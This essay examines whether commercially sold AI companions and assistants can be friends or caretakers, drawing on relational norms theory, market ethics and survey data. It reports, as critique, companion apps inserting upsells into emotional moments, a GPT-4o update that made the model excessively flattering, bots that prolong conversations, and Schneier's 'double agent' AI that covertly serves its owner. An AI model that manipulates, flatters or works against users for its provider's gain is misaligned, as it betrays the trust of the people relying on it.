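# Commercial incentives and the friend or caretaker role of AI assistants

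## Care, payment and the companies behind AI assistants

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people use for tasks, advice and sometimes support. AI companions are conversational systems that companies sell for a continuing personal relationship. Some people treat either kind as a friend or carer, and a business usually runs the software. Critics hold that no business can fill that role because it requires responding to a person's needs, and businesses respond to price instead. Others reply that nurses and nannies have always worked for pay and have often cared about the people they look after, or that the problem is a conflict of interest like those the law already manages for doctors and trustees.

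Mint's *The business of artificial intimacy in the age of loneliness* describes how Kaustubh, a 25-year-old in Hyderabad, tried several AI companion services. He wanted a companion who would chat, show affection and make him feel heard at any hour, with no plans of her own. Some services, including Urvashi AI, repeatedly prompted him to pay for more conversation or more intimate exchanges. He disliked being asked for money, and also that the affection seemed to stop until he paid. He summarized the business as "First make them insecure, then sell security" and gave the companions up. By contrast, Naveen, a 28-year-old from Andhra Pradesh, talks to his AI girlfriend every morning and evening, pays about ₹300 a month (just over US$3) and likes her supportive replies.

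### User, system and provider

Each of these men dealt with both an AI system, which produced the replies, and its provider, the company that builds or runs the system and can change it, price it or withdraw it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls such an arrangement layered because the user's relationship with the system depends on a second, usually commercial, relationship with the provider. A patient's relationship with a doctor can depend in the same way on a contract with an insurer. The second layer is common, but a person who runs an open-source model on their own computer may have no provider to pay.

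Users tend to notice the provider when it changes or withdraws a companion. In 2023 an update to Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, stopped the companions from returning sexual advances, and some users described the change as a real injury to the relationship. OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-4o, a model that many people used as a companion, on 13 February 2026. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, reported that this was partly because the model's potential harms were difficult to limit, and that some users were in mourning. Such decisions by a provider therefore need not be motivated by greed.

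Paywalls can also affect people who use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became known for coding, mathematics and reasoning, but some users had prompted its free chatbot to play a boyfriend or husband. In November 2025 the company limited free use to reduce the load on its servers. Users could no longer continue conversations that had been idle for more than about seven days, and every chat window locked once they reached a daily quota. Paid access for developers had separate rules. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* quotes one reviewer who wrote, "Give me back my husband". Another user now switches to paid access when she reaches a free limit, but says that paying by the token (the unit of text by which providers bill) also spoils the fun.

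### Need and price as rules of a relationship

A request for payment can feel wrong in one conversation and ordinary in another. The anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models may help explain why. He proposed in 1992 that people everywhere coordinate through four basic patterns, and a meal can follow any of them. Under communal sharing, a family eats from one pot, and people give what they can and take what they need without keeping accounts. Under authority ranking, the eldest takes the first portion and the others follow in order. Under equality matching, two neighbours take turns cooking, and both know whose turn it is. Under market pricing, people exchange by ratio, usually in money, and weigh costs against benefits, as when a restaurant charges for each dish.

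Fiske matched the four models to scales of measurement. In communal sharing, people either belong or do not. In authority ranking, they rank one another. In equality matching, they count differences, so one dinner cancels another. In market pricing, they use ratios, which let them compare a dinner with an hour's work or a tank of petrol. Offering one's mother money for Sunday lunch is therefore a mistake whatever the amount, because the lunch belongs to communal sharing, which has no scale for prices. Most relationships involve more than one model. Housemates may share the milk, take turns with the bins and split the rent by the size of the rooms.

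The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills had made a coarser distinction in 1979, between communal and exchange relationships. In a communal relationship, people give benefits because the other person needs them, or to show concern for that person's welfare, and they expect no particular benefit back. In an exchange relationship, people keep track of benefits, and give them because they expect a comparable one in return or owe one for something they have already received. Exchange need not involve money. Two colleagues who swap shifts, for example, are following an exchange rule. "Exchange" in this sense covers much of what Fiske divides between equality matching and market pricing.

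Earp and colleagues, Clark among them, apply a later theory, the relational norms model, to AI. Relational norms are the expectations that attach to a type of relationship, and the model sorts them under four functions, each of which answers a problem that people who live together have to solve:

- Care secures people's welfare by giving benefits in response to need, with no condition of return.
- Transaction balances what each side gives and gets, keeps the terms fair and guards against exploitation.
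- Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, ideally without domination.
- Mating covers finding and keeping a sexual partner.

Care and transaction are based closely on Clark and Mills's communal and exchange rules. Hierarchy and mating draw most on the work of the psychologist Daphne Bugental, though hierarchy also resembles Fiske's authority ranking.

Each type of relationship has a profile of norms that demand or forbid each function, more or less strongly. People expect a parent to provide care and exercise authority, and most societies strongly forbid mating between parent and child. Transaction and hierarchy are acceptable between boss and employee, but sexual remarks are not. Friends owe each other care and typically avoid transaction. These profiles explain why people can judge the same act wrong in one relationship and acceptable in another. A parent who refuses a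 hungry child a meal does something terrible, while a restaurant owner who refuses a customer without money may do nothing wrong.

The same holds for a chatbot. Suppose a user writes that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to, and the chatbot answers that it cannot discuss his personal life. That reply is a sensible limit if the chatbot is a mathematics tutor, but a serious fault if it is a mental health screener.

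Earp and his collaborators used the norms that a US sample reported for different relationships to predict the moral judgments of people outside that sample. The norms predicted those judgments better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did, which is decent evidence that the expectations are real and that they matter. But Earp and colleagues stress that the model describes what people expect and leaves open whether those expectations are good. The expectations also vary. Some people, especially those with insecure attachments, keep track of what they and their friends owe each other. Neighbours may look after one another freely in a farming village but not in a city apartment block.

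When a product is sold as a friend, the contract behind it is a transaction, which conflicts with the expectation that a friend acts out of care and not in exchange for something.

### How the products earn money

Subscriptions are the main source of income for many companion platforms. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes an industry that relies largely on subscriptions, premium features and "freemium" plans, in which the basic product is free and the rest costs extra. It contrasts this with the older internet business of selling behavioural data into advertising markets. SaathiyaAI, an Indian app, charges ₹99 a week or ₹199 a month for voice notes, games, "spicy chat" and an ad-free service.

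Companies also sell the relationship in smaller pieces through in-app purchases, often using a made-up currency. Urvashi sells 100 coins for ₹99 and 1,000 for ₹499, about half as much per coin. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked step by step through five widely used companion apps in November 2025 (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky), first without paying and then with a subscription, and found such a currency in all five. The currency hides how much real money users have spent and tends to leave them with a small balance that they can use only in the app. Users can spend it on items for the character or on more and better generated content. On Linky they can also spend it on random card draws, which Rauh and colleagues class as gambling.

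Companion apps can place sales pitches within the relationship itself. Paradot told one tester that the companion was forming memories, but when the tester clicked to see them, an upgrade offer appeared first. In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports their allegation that the bots send messages about the premium version at especially emotional or sexually charged moments. This is only an allegation, and Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

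Advertising plays a smaller part, though HiWaifu showed an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a user opened a chat, and ChatGPT has begun to carry ads. The part that data plays is harder to see and to value. Mozilla's *Replika*, an undated privacy review, warns that the app records everything users share in conversation, including photographs and voice messages, and shares their behavioural data with advertisers, possibly for money. Even a company that sells no data can gain from it by training its models on intimate conversations, which makes them better at getting users to confide more.

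These sources of income do not all reward the same behaviour. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber on a flat fee costs the provider more the longer she talks, and the provider mainly needs her to renew. Coins and advertisements bring in more money with each exchange. Commercial pressure on a companion could therefore favour attachment, long sessions or, as at DeepSeek, shorter ones.

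### How many people, and how much money

Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, counted 337 active companion apps with revenue worldwide in mid-2025, 128 of them released that year. It estimated that companion apps took in $82 million in the first half of 2025 and would pass $120 million by December (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). Total spending on them had reached about $221 million by July 2025, according to the Appfigures data in Jain (2026), *Strengthening Bonds Or Selling Solitude?*, and the top tenth of the apps collected 89% of the revenue. Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, put consumer spending on all generative AI apps at nearly $5 billion for 2025 and forecast more than double that for 2026 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Generative AI apps on track to surpass $10B in consumer spending*). By the two firms' estimates, companion apps had only about 2% or 3% of the market in 2025.

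The companion figures are over a year old and, more importantly, leave out ChatGPT and the other general-purpose assistants, where people seem to do most of their confiding. The best recent evidence comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026 and drew a sample of 1,000 "AI companion users" from them. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, the best-known companion service on the list.

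When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% of the companion users said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated than that. Companion users make up 27% of American adults who use the internet, so those who said yes are about 8% of that population. The centre defines companion users broadly, including anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Amusement was the most common qualifying use, at 66%, while 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

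In a smaller poll of 353 Americans by the polling firm Verasight in September 2025, 11% said they had described an AI to others as a friend or partner within the past month. Only 3% had bought or subscribed to a companion product, according to Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told*. The margin of error is nearly seven points, so neither number is precise, but the gap between them fits the Elon finding that people befriend assistants that weren't sold to them as friends.

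In the Elon sample, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had much trust that the conversations stay private. One respondent wrote that AI is good at making them feel cared for, and added, "That's what it is paid to do."

### Three separate questions

That remark, like Kaustubh's complaint, combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether care that a company sells can be care at all. Earp and colleagues note that helpful acts also occur in paid relationships, and they distinguish care by its motive, which is concern for the other person's well-being for its own sake. They also assume that present AI systems feel nothing and want nothing for anyone's sake. Someone who thinks care means reliably meeting needs will reach a different answer from the same facts, and no survey of users can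 settle who is right.

Whether mixing the norms of care with those of transaction harms a relationship is a question for psychology. Experiments can help answer it because researchers can vary the mixture and observe how people respond. A nanny may love a child and still spoil the evening by bringing up her overtime pay at bedtime. Naveen, however, pays for his AI companion and seems content, regardless of what the companion can feel.

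Whether the provider's financial interest changes what the system does is a separate question, and a user may never notice if it does. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that exploit the human impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking. This is the users' impression, and finding the cause requires testing the products and knowing something about how their makers built them. A provider can have a financial motive and still leave the system unchanged. A system might also prolong conversations without anyone intending to profit, because it learned to talk from people who find it hard to say goodbye.

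## The objection that a product cannot be a friend or caretaker

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) writes of the internet services people already use, "They're not friends; they're services," and he expects the same to be true of AI. Schneier, who works on computer security, separates two kinds of trust. People trust a friend as a person, but they trust a stranger or a company because laws and technology make its behaviour predictable. Someone who needs a parcel taken across town can rely on a friend's character, or pay the post office and rely on a system of rules. A user who treats a company's AI as a friend therefore gives it the wrong kind of trust, and Schneier thinks companies profit from the mistake.

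Critics who say a product cannot be a friend or caretaker may have quite different reasons. Some argue from motive, saying that nothing in the product is concerned for the user. Others argue from norms, saying that friendship and sale follow contradictory rules, or from interests, saying that the company gains from outcomes that are bad for the user. Only the argument from norms makes a commercial friend a contradiction in terms. If the argument from motive succeeds, the product lacks something every friend must have, though the lack may have little to do with money. The argument from interests establishes a risk, which could be large in one product and small in another.

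### The argument from motive

1. To care about someone is to be concerned for their well-being for its own sake.
2. A friend or caretaker must care about the person in this sense.
3. An AI system has no such concern. Its caring behaviour depends on what the provider chooses to build and sell.
4. The provider makes those choices for the sake of revenue and not for the sake of the user.
5. So nobody on the other side of the relationship cares about the user, and the product is neither a friend nor a caretaker.

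Earp and colleagues use this definition of care, but the idea is ancient. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides friendships by whether people love each other for usefulness, pleasure or character. Friends of utility wish each other well only as far as each benefits, and they part when the benefit ends. Only friends who love each other's character wish each other good for the friend's own sake. Aristotle also requires goodwill on both sides, so he thinks nobody can be friends with wine, which a drinker wants to keep well only so that he can drink it. A companion with no wishes of its own fails that test whoever owns it. Still, Aristotle counts friendships of utility as friendships of a lesser kind, so he does not support the view that any hope of gain makes a friendship false.

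The premise about the system combines two claims. The first is Earp and colleagues' assumption that present systems feel and want nothing. The second is that the caring behaviour is contingent, which alone shows little, because human affection also depends on upbringing, health and who lives nearby. The test is whether the concern would survive a change that made it inconvenient. Earp and colleagues call such concern "robust", a term they borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A friend who would drop someone for losing his job is a poor friend even while he still has it, and an AI companion whose warmth ends when payment lapses has the same defect.

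Another objection is that an AI system gives up nothing by listening to any one user, because it can attend to a great many at once, limited only by computing power. On some views, loving a person partly means giving them attention that could have gone to others.

The premise about the provider's motives is too sweeping, since people who work at a company may well care about its users. But the argument barely depends on that premise. If AI systems have no concern for anyone, then a charity's companion does not care about its users either, and neither does an open-source model on the user's own laptop. The argument from motive is therefore mostly an objection to AI friends in general, though commerce adds one more reason why the warmth might stop.

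The objection works better against friends than against caretakers. A caretaker may need only to show what Earp and colleagues call caring behaviour, which means attending to a person's needs for whatever reason. A nurse washes and feeds patients because that is her job, and she would probably stop if the hospital stopped paying her, though she may also come to care about some of them. The patients understand this arrangement, and they may still have a caretaker on days when she feels nothing in particular.

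### Parents, nanny and child

Earp and colleagues explain the layered relationship using the example of a nanny, who also works for money. Hiring her creates two relationships. She and the parents exchange work for wages, though affection may grow between them. She and the child have a relationship of care and hierarchy, in which she meets his needs, asks for nothing in return and may discipline him. The employment contract limits both the care and the hierarchy, so she typically owes him neither comfort nor discipline while she is on holiday.

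Parents pay a nanny to care for their child, but the user of an AI companion usually pays for her own care, so the person who needs comfort is also the customer. The provider mainly shapes how the AI interacts with the user, often for profit, and doesn't have the kind of relationship with the AI that parents have with a nanny.

The comparison is weakest when the arrangement ends. Parents who can no longer afford the nanny still love the child, and they will prepare him for the change as well as they can. The nanny may have grown fond of him too, and may take more care over the goodbye than her contract requires. According to Earp and colleagues, a provider has no intrinsic interest in maintaining a relationship with the user or making it good for her, unless doing so is to its advantage. It might even be indifferent to her dependence on the companion if it can earn more by using its computers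 for something else, and the system cannot grow fond of her and object.

This contrast compares good parents with an ordinary company, but some parents are neglectful, and some companies employ people who worry about their users. There is still a difference, because a company can be good by business standards without feeling anything for its users, whereas a parent who feels nothing for their child has failed as a parent.

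In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026), one of Earp's co-authors, identifies another difference between a nanny and an AI companion. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter at bedtime, but they cannot change her temperament. If they dislike it, they must hire someone else, and the child will notice that she is a different person. A provider can change a companion's temperament overnight while keeping its name and conversation history, as Replika's provider did in 2023.

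Lange calls this power constitutive control. The provider determines how the system responds, can alter the responses without the system's consent or resistance, and can end it altogether. He argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions that rule out such control:

- Independence: what each party contributes comes from that party and not from an outsider's specifications.
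- Non-control: no outsider can alter at will how either party behaves towards the other.
- Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.

An AI companion and its user meet none of these conditions. A nanny and a child meet all of them, and so do a customer and the barista he chats with each morning, even though her manager sets her hours and uniform.

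Lange thinks that telling the user about the provider would not solve the problem. He compares the user to Roxane in Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who falls for the words that Christian speaks beneath her balcony while Cyrano, in hiding, feeds them to him. Even if Roxane had known, she could not have held Christian to words that were not his, and she was not addressing Cyrano. Likewise, a user who knows everything about the provider cannot call it to account within the conversation in which she came to trust the companion.

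Lange concludes that a provider does wrong when it designs a product to make people expect commitment and keeps this power for itself, unless weightier reasons justify doing so. Profit weakens the provider's excuses but is not what makes the conduct wrong, since a non-profit could do the same. A companion that users host and control themselves would avoid this wrong. Because the conclusion does not depend on whether the AI feels anything, it would hold even if the argument from motive were mistaken about the AI's inner life.

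It is less clear why the provider must answer to the user inside the conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Lange would regard a reversal like that as another product decision, not an acknowledgement between friends. He is right, but a user who mainly wants good treatment may not mind where the correction comes from.

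### The argument from norms

Suppose a woman whose father has just died is talking to her AI companion at midnight when she runs out of the coins she uses to pay for replies.

1. Under communal sharing, a friend answers a need without asking for anything in return.
2. Under market pricing, a seller supplies what the customer pays for and withholds it otherwise.
3. A company that sells a friend must follow both rules for the same replies.
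4. When a user in need has not paid, communal sharing requires a reply and market pricing requires silence.
5. So no company can sell a friend and consistently follow the rules of both friendship and sale.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, supply the theory behind this objection. They hold that Fiske's relational models are discrete, with no intermediate forms, and that no higher rule decides between them when they conflict. They call two values constitutively incommensurable when people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it, or as they put it, "to compare is to destroy". On this view, someone who can name the sum for which he would give up a friend is not a true friend. This claim is stronger than saying that people find such sums hard to work out, and because it concerns what people believe, experiments on taboo trade-offs can test it.

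The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a moral version of the argument. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (2008, first printed in 1990), she asks which goods people may properly trade. A Pomona College teaching handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, lists the norms she thinks suit market goods. Under these norms, dealings are impersonal, each side looks after itself, and only the buyer enjoys the good. The seller responds to wants, whatever the reasons for them, and a dissatisfied buyer leaves instead of arguing.

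The norms about wants and leaving fit AI companions uncomfortably well. If a man wants another hour of reassurance at three in the morning, a friend might tell him to go to bed, but a seller of reassurance has no reason to refuse him. A user who dislikes what her companion has become can cancel her subscription, though she may lose months of shared history.

Anderson thinks that market norms damage personal goods by treating them as the wrong kind of thing. A gift matters because of who gave it, and a couple share a marriage that they cannot divide between them. Contracts over housework, for example, threaten to "undermine the goods of commitment and intimacy proper to marriage". But they don't make those goods impossible, since couples do sign such contracts and stay married.

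Other philosophers disagree about how much selling a good damages it. Michael Sandel, in Boston Review, considers a wedding toast that the speaker has secretly bought from a professional. He thinks the purchase makes the toast less valuable, even though it may still move the guests, and he suspects that it moves them only if they don't know it was bought. Debra Satz replies in *The Egalitarian Intuition*, also in Boston Review, that friendship is one of the few goods that selling destroys outright. She doubts that worries about corruption give much guidance about other goods. The argument from norms works only if friendship is as fragile as Satz thinks. But an AI companion's replies are in some ways more like the toast, because a user can buy them and still find them moving, although she knows that she paid and the wedding guests don't know that the speaker did.

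Badhwar argues in *Friendship and commercial societies* that market relationships and friendships are both voluntary and reciprocal, and that ethical norms support both. This fairly corrects the idea that sellers care only about the price, but it does not show that anyone can sell a friendship. A grocer may be honest, and even a friend of his customers, without selling friendship.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that both rules govern the same replies. Housemates combine several models, and Fiske and Tetlock point out that nothing in a model determines when to use it. Culture supplies most of the rules for when to use each one, and these are often ambiguous in new circumstances such as AI companionship. A nanny's employers can follow market pricing when they pay her and leave her to follow communal sharing while she bathes the child. A companion with a flat monthly fee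 separates the two in much the same way, because no single reply has a price. The conflict then arises when the subscription lapses, rather than each time the user runs out of coins.

A provider could also decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict. Hospitals often treat an emergency first and send the bill later, and a companion app could keep answering the bereaved woman whatever her balance. People would probably accept this, because Fiske and Tetlock expect them to mind much less when communal norms enter a commercial relationship than when prices enter a communal one.

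A critic could say that the contradiction is in the reasons for answering rather than in the answers. Even when the woman has paid, a friend would answer because she is grieving and a seller because she is a customer. But people often act for two reasons at once, and a critic who insists that only her grief may count has returned to the argument from motive. The rules themselves do conflict when a product charges by the message, but other products can largely avoid this.

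### The dilemma of salience

Earp and colleagues think that a provider whose AI system acts as a friend or romantic partner faces a dilemma over how noticeable to make two facts: that the system's kindness depends on programming, and that the user and the provider are engaged in a transaction. If the provider keeps reminding the user of these facts to avoid misleading her, she may feel unsettled or disappointed that her friend does not really care about her. If the facts stay in the background, she may come to believe, or half believe, that the system has her best interests at heart, and so tell it things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

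A version of this problem also arises between people. In a response to the sociologist Gabriel Rossman on Cato Unbound, Fiske describes how people present a relationship as following one relational model when it follows another. Rossman's cases are market exchanges that a culture forbids, so people disguise them as something innocent, such as a gift between friends. Fiske argues that people can disguise any model as any other. For instance, an official who favours his family may pretend that they won a contract with the lowest bid.

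Such disguises work through plausible deniability, so they can last even when everyone knows what is going on and believes that the others know, as long as nobody says it openly. Fiske also describes pretences that fool no one. People buy a friend coffee as though it were a gift and protest if the friend offers to pay them back, but they expect a coffee in return. Both understand this, and the pretence makes the occasion more pleasant. At the other extreme are confidence tricks, and in between are cases where people do not notice what they are doing.

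A companion app could fall almost anywhere in this range. The user knows she is buying something, because she has seen the price and entered her card details. Any disguise is in the conversation, as with Paradot's message about memories that led to an upgrade offer. A user who treats her companion as a kind of fiction may enjoy the pretence and lose nothing by it, but one who believes that it misses her is closer to being the victim of a trick.

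Aristotle describes friends of utility who give as if to a friend but expect repayment as if for a loan. He also says that a person who has deceived himself about why another loves him should blame himself. But if the other pretended to love him for his character, he may complain with more justice than the victim of a counterfeiter, because the thing falsified is worth more than money. A companion that a company designed to profess love seems closer to this pretence. When a lonely person has coaxed a general-purpose assistant into the role, it looks more like self-deception, although Lange would still hold the provider partly responsible if it could foresee such use and did nothing.

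The dilemma depends on a user who expects the unpaid care of a friend. Earp and colleagues accept that a nurse's patient, or the user of an AI in a nurse's role, can openly expect to pay. They also think some isolated people could benefit substantially from a companion they knowingly pay for. Reminders might therefore disappoint only some users. Lange doubts that knowledge makes much difference, because people who know they are talking to an AI still come to expect commitment from one that remembers what they said and answers kindly. If he is right, users could remain too trusting even if a provider gave every reminder.

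### The argument from interests

1. A friend or caretaker does not sacrifice the person's interests to their own when the two conflict.
2. The provider controls how the AI system behaves.
3. The provider can gain from outcomes that are bad for the user, such as dependence, overspending or careless disclosure.
4. The user often cannot tell whether the provider's interests have shaped a reply.
5. So the user runs a continuing risk that the system will work against her while it appears to be on her side.

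Schneier calls such a system a double agent because it seems to work for the user but secretly also works for its corporate owner. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best deal, or because the hotel paid the AI company. He expects the problem to be worse with AI than with earlier services because people will talk to it in ordinary language, confide more in it and often have little choice but to rely on it.

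Earp and colleagues point to ways a provider can gain that are harder to see than a commission. A subscriber who thinks a monthly fee is a fair trade for company might change her mind if she knew what the data from her conversations was worth. An AI companion can also act as if it has done her a favour, which may make her feel she owes it something. She cannot repay a system that has no welfare, but the time, money or information she gives in return can benefit the provider.

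Lange adds that the provider helps create the vulnerability it gains from. A doctor's patients are already ill when they arrive, whereas a companion's designers make people attached to it and then control it. This contrast is slightly overstated, since many users are lonely before they download a companion, but it is a good reason to hold the provider to at least a doctor's standard.

The idea of a commercial product as a friend is still coherent, because human friends often have conflicting interests too. A man may want his closest friend to turn down a job in another city, but he is still her friend if he advises her honestly. Bad advice would count against him, just as bad advice from an assistant would count against its provider. The provider has a commercial reason to tilt the assistant's advice in its own favor, but whether it does so depends on its pricing, its reputation, the law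 and the people who work there.

Schneier is less trusting, writing that corporations are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with". His remedy is regulation, which he believes could turn AI systems into trustworthy services, though never into friends. The law might, for example, impose a duty of loyalty, which would require a provider to use its power over users' affairs in the users' interest. If Schneier is right about corporations, the risk to users depends largely on what the law allows.

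## The reply that paid care can still be care

Nurses, therapists, nannies and teachers work for money, and many of them care about the people they look after. Critics of AI companions rarely deny this, so they need to say what a nurse has that an AI companion lacks.

In *The Commodification of Care*, Claassen (2011) defends paid care for people who cannot manage without help, such as small children and frail elderly people. Like Earp and colleagues, he separates meeting a person's needs from being concerned about that person. If only care with the right motive counted, much washing, feeding and lifting would be excluded from the discussion. He therefore says that care occurs whenever someone responds to a reasonable demand for it, and that it can be better or worse.

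Claassen considers the objection that nobody can buy concern for another person. He agrees that a nurse should not offer a patient more caring for an extra $50. But a nursing home has to choose between cheap staff and well-trained staff, and decide how long a nurse spends with each patient. Unpaid care also involves a trade-off with money, because a daughter who looks after her father gives up time in which she could earn. So if real care allowed no such trade-offs, nobody could provide it.

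The argument that paid care can still be care fits some companion apps better than others. A flat subscription resembles a nursing home's budget, but charging for a more affectionate reply is like a nurse improperly offering a patient more affection for money.

Another objection is that care, unlike a contract, is open-ended. Claassen replies that many service contracts leave the details open. A contract can fix the hours and the kind of care, and someone else can take over when a shift ends. Open-ended care is less of a problem for an AI companion than for a nurse because the AI does not tire.

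However, Claassen is defending paid carers, and he uses friendship as the standard example of something money cannot buy. In *Love Labour as a Distinct and Non-Commodifiable Form of Care Labour*, Lynch (2007) separates general care work from "love labour", the work that keeps a person's closest relationships going. She argues that only general care work can become a commodity. On her view, a company might sell something like nursing, but not the care a sister gives by phoning every Sunday.

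### Matching the payment to the relationship

In *The Purchase of Intimacy*, the sociologist Zelizer (2005) argues against the common belief that money and intimacy spoil each other, which she calls the "hostile worlds" view. She points out how much money passes between people who love each other. Parents give their children allowances and help with mortgages, migrants send wages home, and friends lend each other money.

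Shared money can be evidence of love. When Patricia McAneney died in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, the federal compensation fund paid her brother. Margaret Cruz, her partner of almost twenty years, sued him for a share. Cruz cited their shared mortgage and credit cards as evidence of their relationship, along with the life insurance policies in which each had named the other. The judge refused to dismiss her claim and ruled that she was entitled to at least part of the award.

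Zelizer also rejects the opposite view, that intimacy is just another market. She argues that people mix the two all the time and take great care over how they do it. A hundred-dollar bill can be a wage, an allowance or a present, and people quarrel over which it was as well as over the amount. Zelizer uses the term "relational work" for the effort to match a relationship with transactions and forms of payment that suit it, and to distinguish it from relationships it resembles. A courting couple, for instance, may exchange expensive presents but take care not to be mistaken for a prostitute and a client.

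Zelizer's most useful example here is psychotherapy, because the treatment depends on the relationship and the patient pays for it. She quotes an American legal guide in which Reid advises therapists to charge ordinary money and avoid special arrangements such as barter and free or discounted sessions, which complicate the treatment. Therapists also should not accept substantial gifts or profit from an investment tip that a patient lets slip. Reid reasons that money is consistent, so the therapist can predict and understand how patients will react to it.

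Several companion apps do roughly the opposite. They charge in coins or, like Paradot, make sales offers within the relationship. Zelizer's account gives a reason to object to these practices without objecting to payment as such. A fixed fee that the user pays outside the conversation would be much closer to what Reid recommends.

But the people Zelizer describes negotiate with each other. A nanny and a mother can work out whether a Christmas bonus is a gift or back pay. In a companion app, the coins are there before the user arrives, and the companion has no authority to change them. Zelizer also says that intimate relationships survive only with institutional support, such as tax rules for married couples. A student and teacher rarely have to work out how to behave, because everyone around them already knows. AI companions are too new to have such shared expectations, and for now the provider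 writes most of the rules.

Her evidence shows that money need not destroy a close relationship. She accepts, however, that markets often produce unjust results and that complaints about hostile worlds are often about inequality, power or exploitation.

### Wages and the people who earn them

The economists Nancy Folbre and Julie Nelson argued in 2000 that pay can weaken carers' wish to help if it feels like control, but strengthen it if it feels like recognition. Revaluing Care's *Buying Care* describes many transactions as mixing calculation and affection to varying degrees, and stresses that emotional connection affects the quality of paid care.

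Unpaid carers have mixed motives too. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *For Love and Money*, Paula England, Folbre and Carrie Leana discuss a range of motives, including family responsibility. A son may visit his mother every day out of duty and resent it, while her paid carer looks forward to seeing her. How little someone is paid is therefore a poor test of how much they care. Some scholars of care work call carers "prisoners of love" because employers can pay them less when concern for the people they look after keeps them from leaving.

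Claassen cites a study of home health care in which payment itself did not seem to be the problem, although carers found ways to pretend that money played no part in their dealings with clients. Many minded the bureaucracy more. Insurers, investors and public agencies pay for most formal care, and they press for standard procedures and less time with each patient. The American Prospect's *Care Trembling* (2001) describes the same pressure from business and government, which reduces care to what fits in the boxes on a form.

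The argument about wages doesn't apply well to AI. Good pay lets a kind person afford to stay in nursing, but an AI system earns nothing, and the user's money goes to a company that may never have thought about her individually. Cost pressure, however, can affect AI companionship much as it affects nursing. DeepSeek users lost their AI boyfriends because of a server budget, and a patient might lose ten minutes of a nurse's visit for a similar reason.

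### What a price signals

In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski (2015) argue against what they call semiotic objections to markets, which hold that selling something is wrong because of what the sale communicates, even if it harms and exploits nobody. A 2015 post on Philosophical Disquisitions, the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, gives the example of a person who suddenly offers to pay their spouse. The offer seems to imply that the payer's time is worth more than the spouse's.

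Brennan and Jaworski reply that money has no essential meaning. In an extract from their book, published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015), they explain that they are relativists about what people take market exchange to mean, but not about morality. They think people have reason to change a convention that stops them from using a beneficial market. Paying for an AI companion might one day seem no more insulting to the friendship than paying the phone company for a call to a friend.

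They are probably right about the symbolism, and the embarrassment some users feel about paying may well fade. But Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that point and still thinks their argument fails to answer many of the objections it targets. He thinks a transaction can embody the wrong attitude to a good, whatever the sale symbolises.

In *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"*, Jonker uses the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what something indicates and what it expresses. Smoke on the horizon can indicate a fire, because fire causes smoke. It can also express a call to war, if people have agreed to use it that way. A new agreement would change what the smoke expresses, but the smoke would still indicate a fire. When Kaustubh's companion stopped being affectionate until he paid, the interruption indicated that the affection depended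 on payment, and no change in the meaning of money would alter that.

### One relational model inside another

The argument from norms relies on relational models theory, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* explains that the theory also allows any model to contain another. A restaurant customer pays for service, so the outer model is market pricing. Within it, the customer gives orders and the waiter carries them out, which is authority ranking. When a judge fits a sentence to the seriousness of a crime, the outer model is authority ranking and the inner one is market pricing. She uses a ratio, which is market pricing, but only because her authority entitles her to.

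Paid nursing and companion apps can work in the same way, with communal sharing nested inside market pricing. This removes the strict contradiction between the two models. Fiske and Tetlock may still be right that the models never blend, because nested models can each apply at their own level without blending.

When one relationship model operates inside another, it still matters which is the outer one, because the outer one can determine when the inner one ends. A waiter, for example, stops taking a customer's orders after the restaurant closes. Many families use the reverse order. Parents who divide the clothing budget between their children in proportion to need use arithmetic to serve communal sharing. Someone who subscribes to an AI companion may reasonably want communal sharing to be the outer model, as it is in these families.

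### Danaher on performance

Unlike the nurse, present AI systems presumably have no motives of their own. Danaher doubts that this matters as much as it seems to. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he says Aristotle's highest form of friendship requires shared values, honesty, equality and varied shared activities. Critics say that robots can only fake these things. Danaher replies that nobody has direct access to a human friend's mind either, so people judge their friends entirely by how they behave. He thought robots did not yet behave well enough, but that a robot whose behaviour matched a human friend's could be a friend in the full sense. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), also by Danaher, defends the same conclusion.

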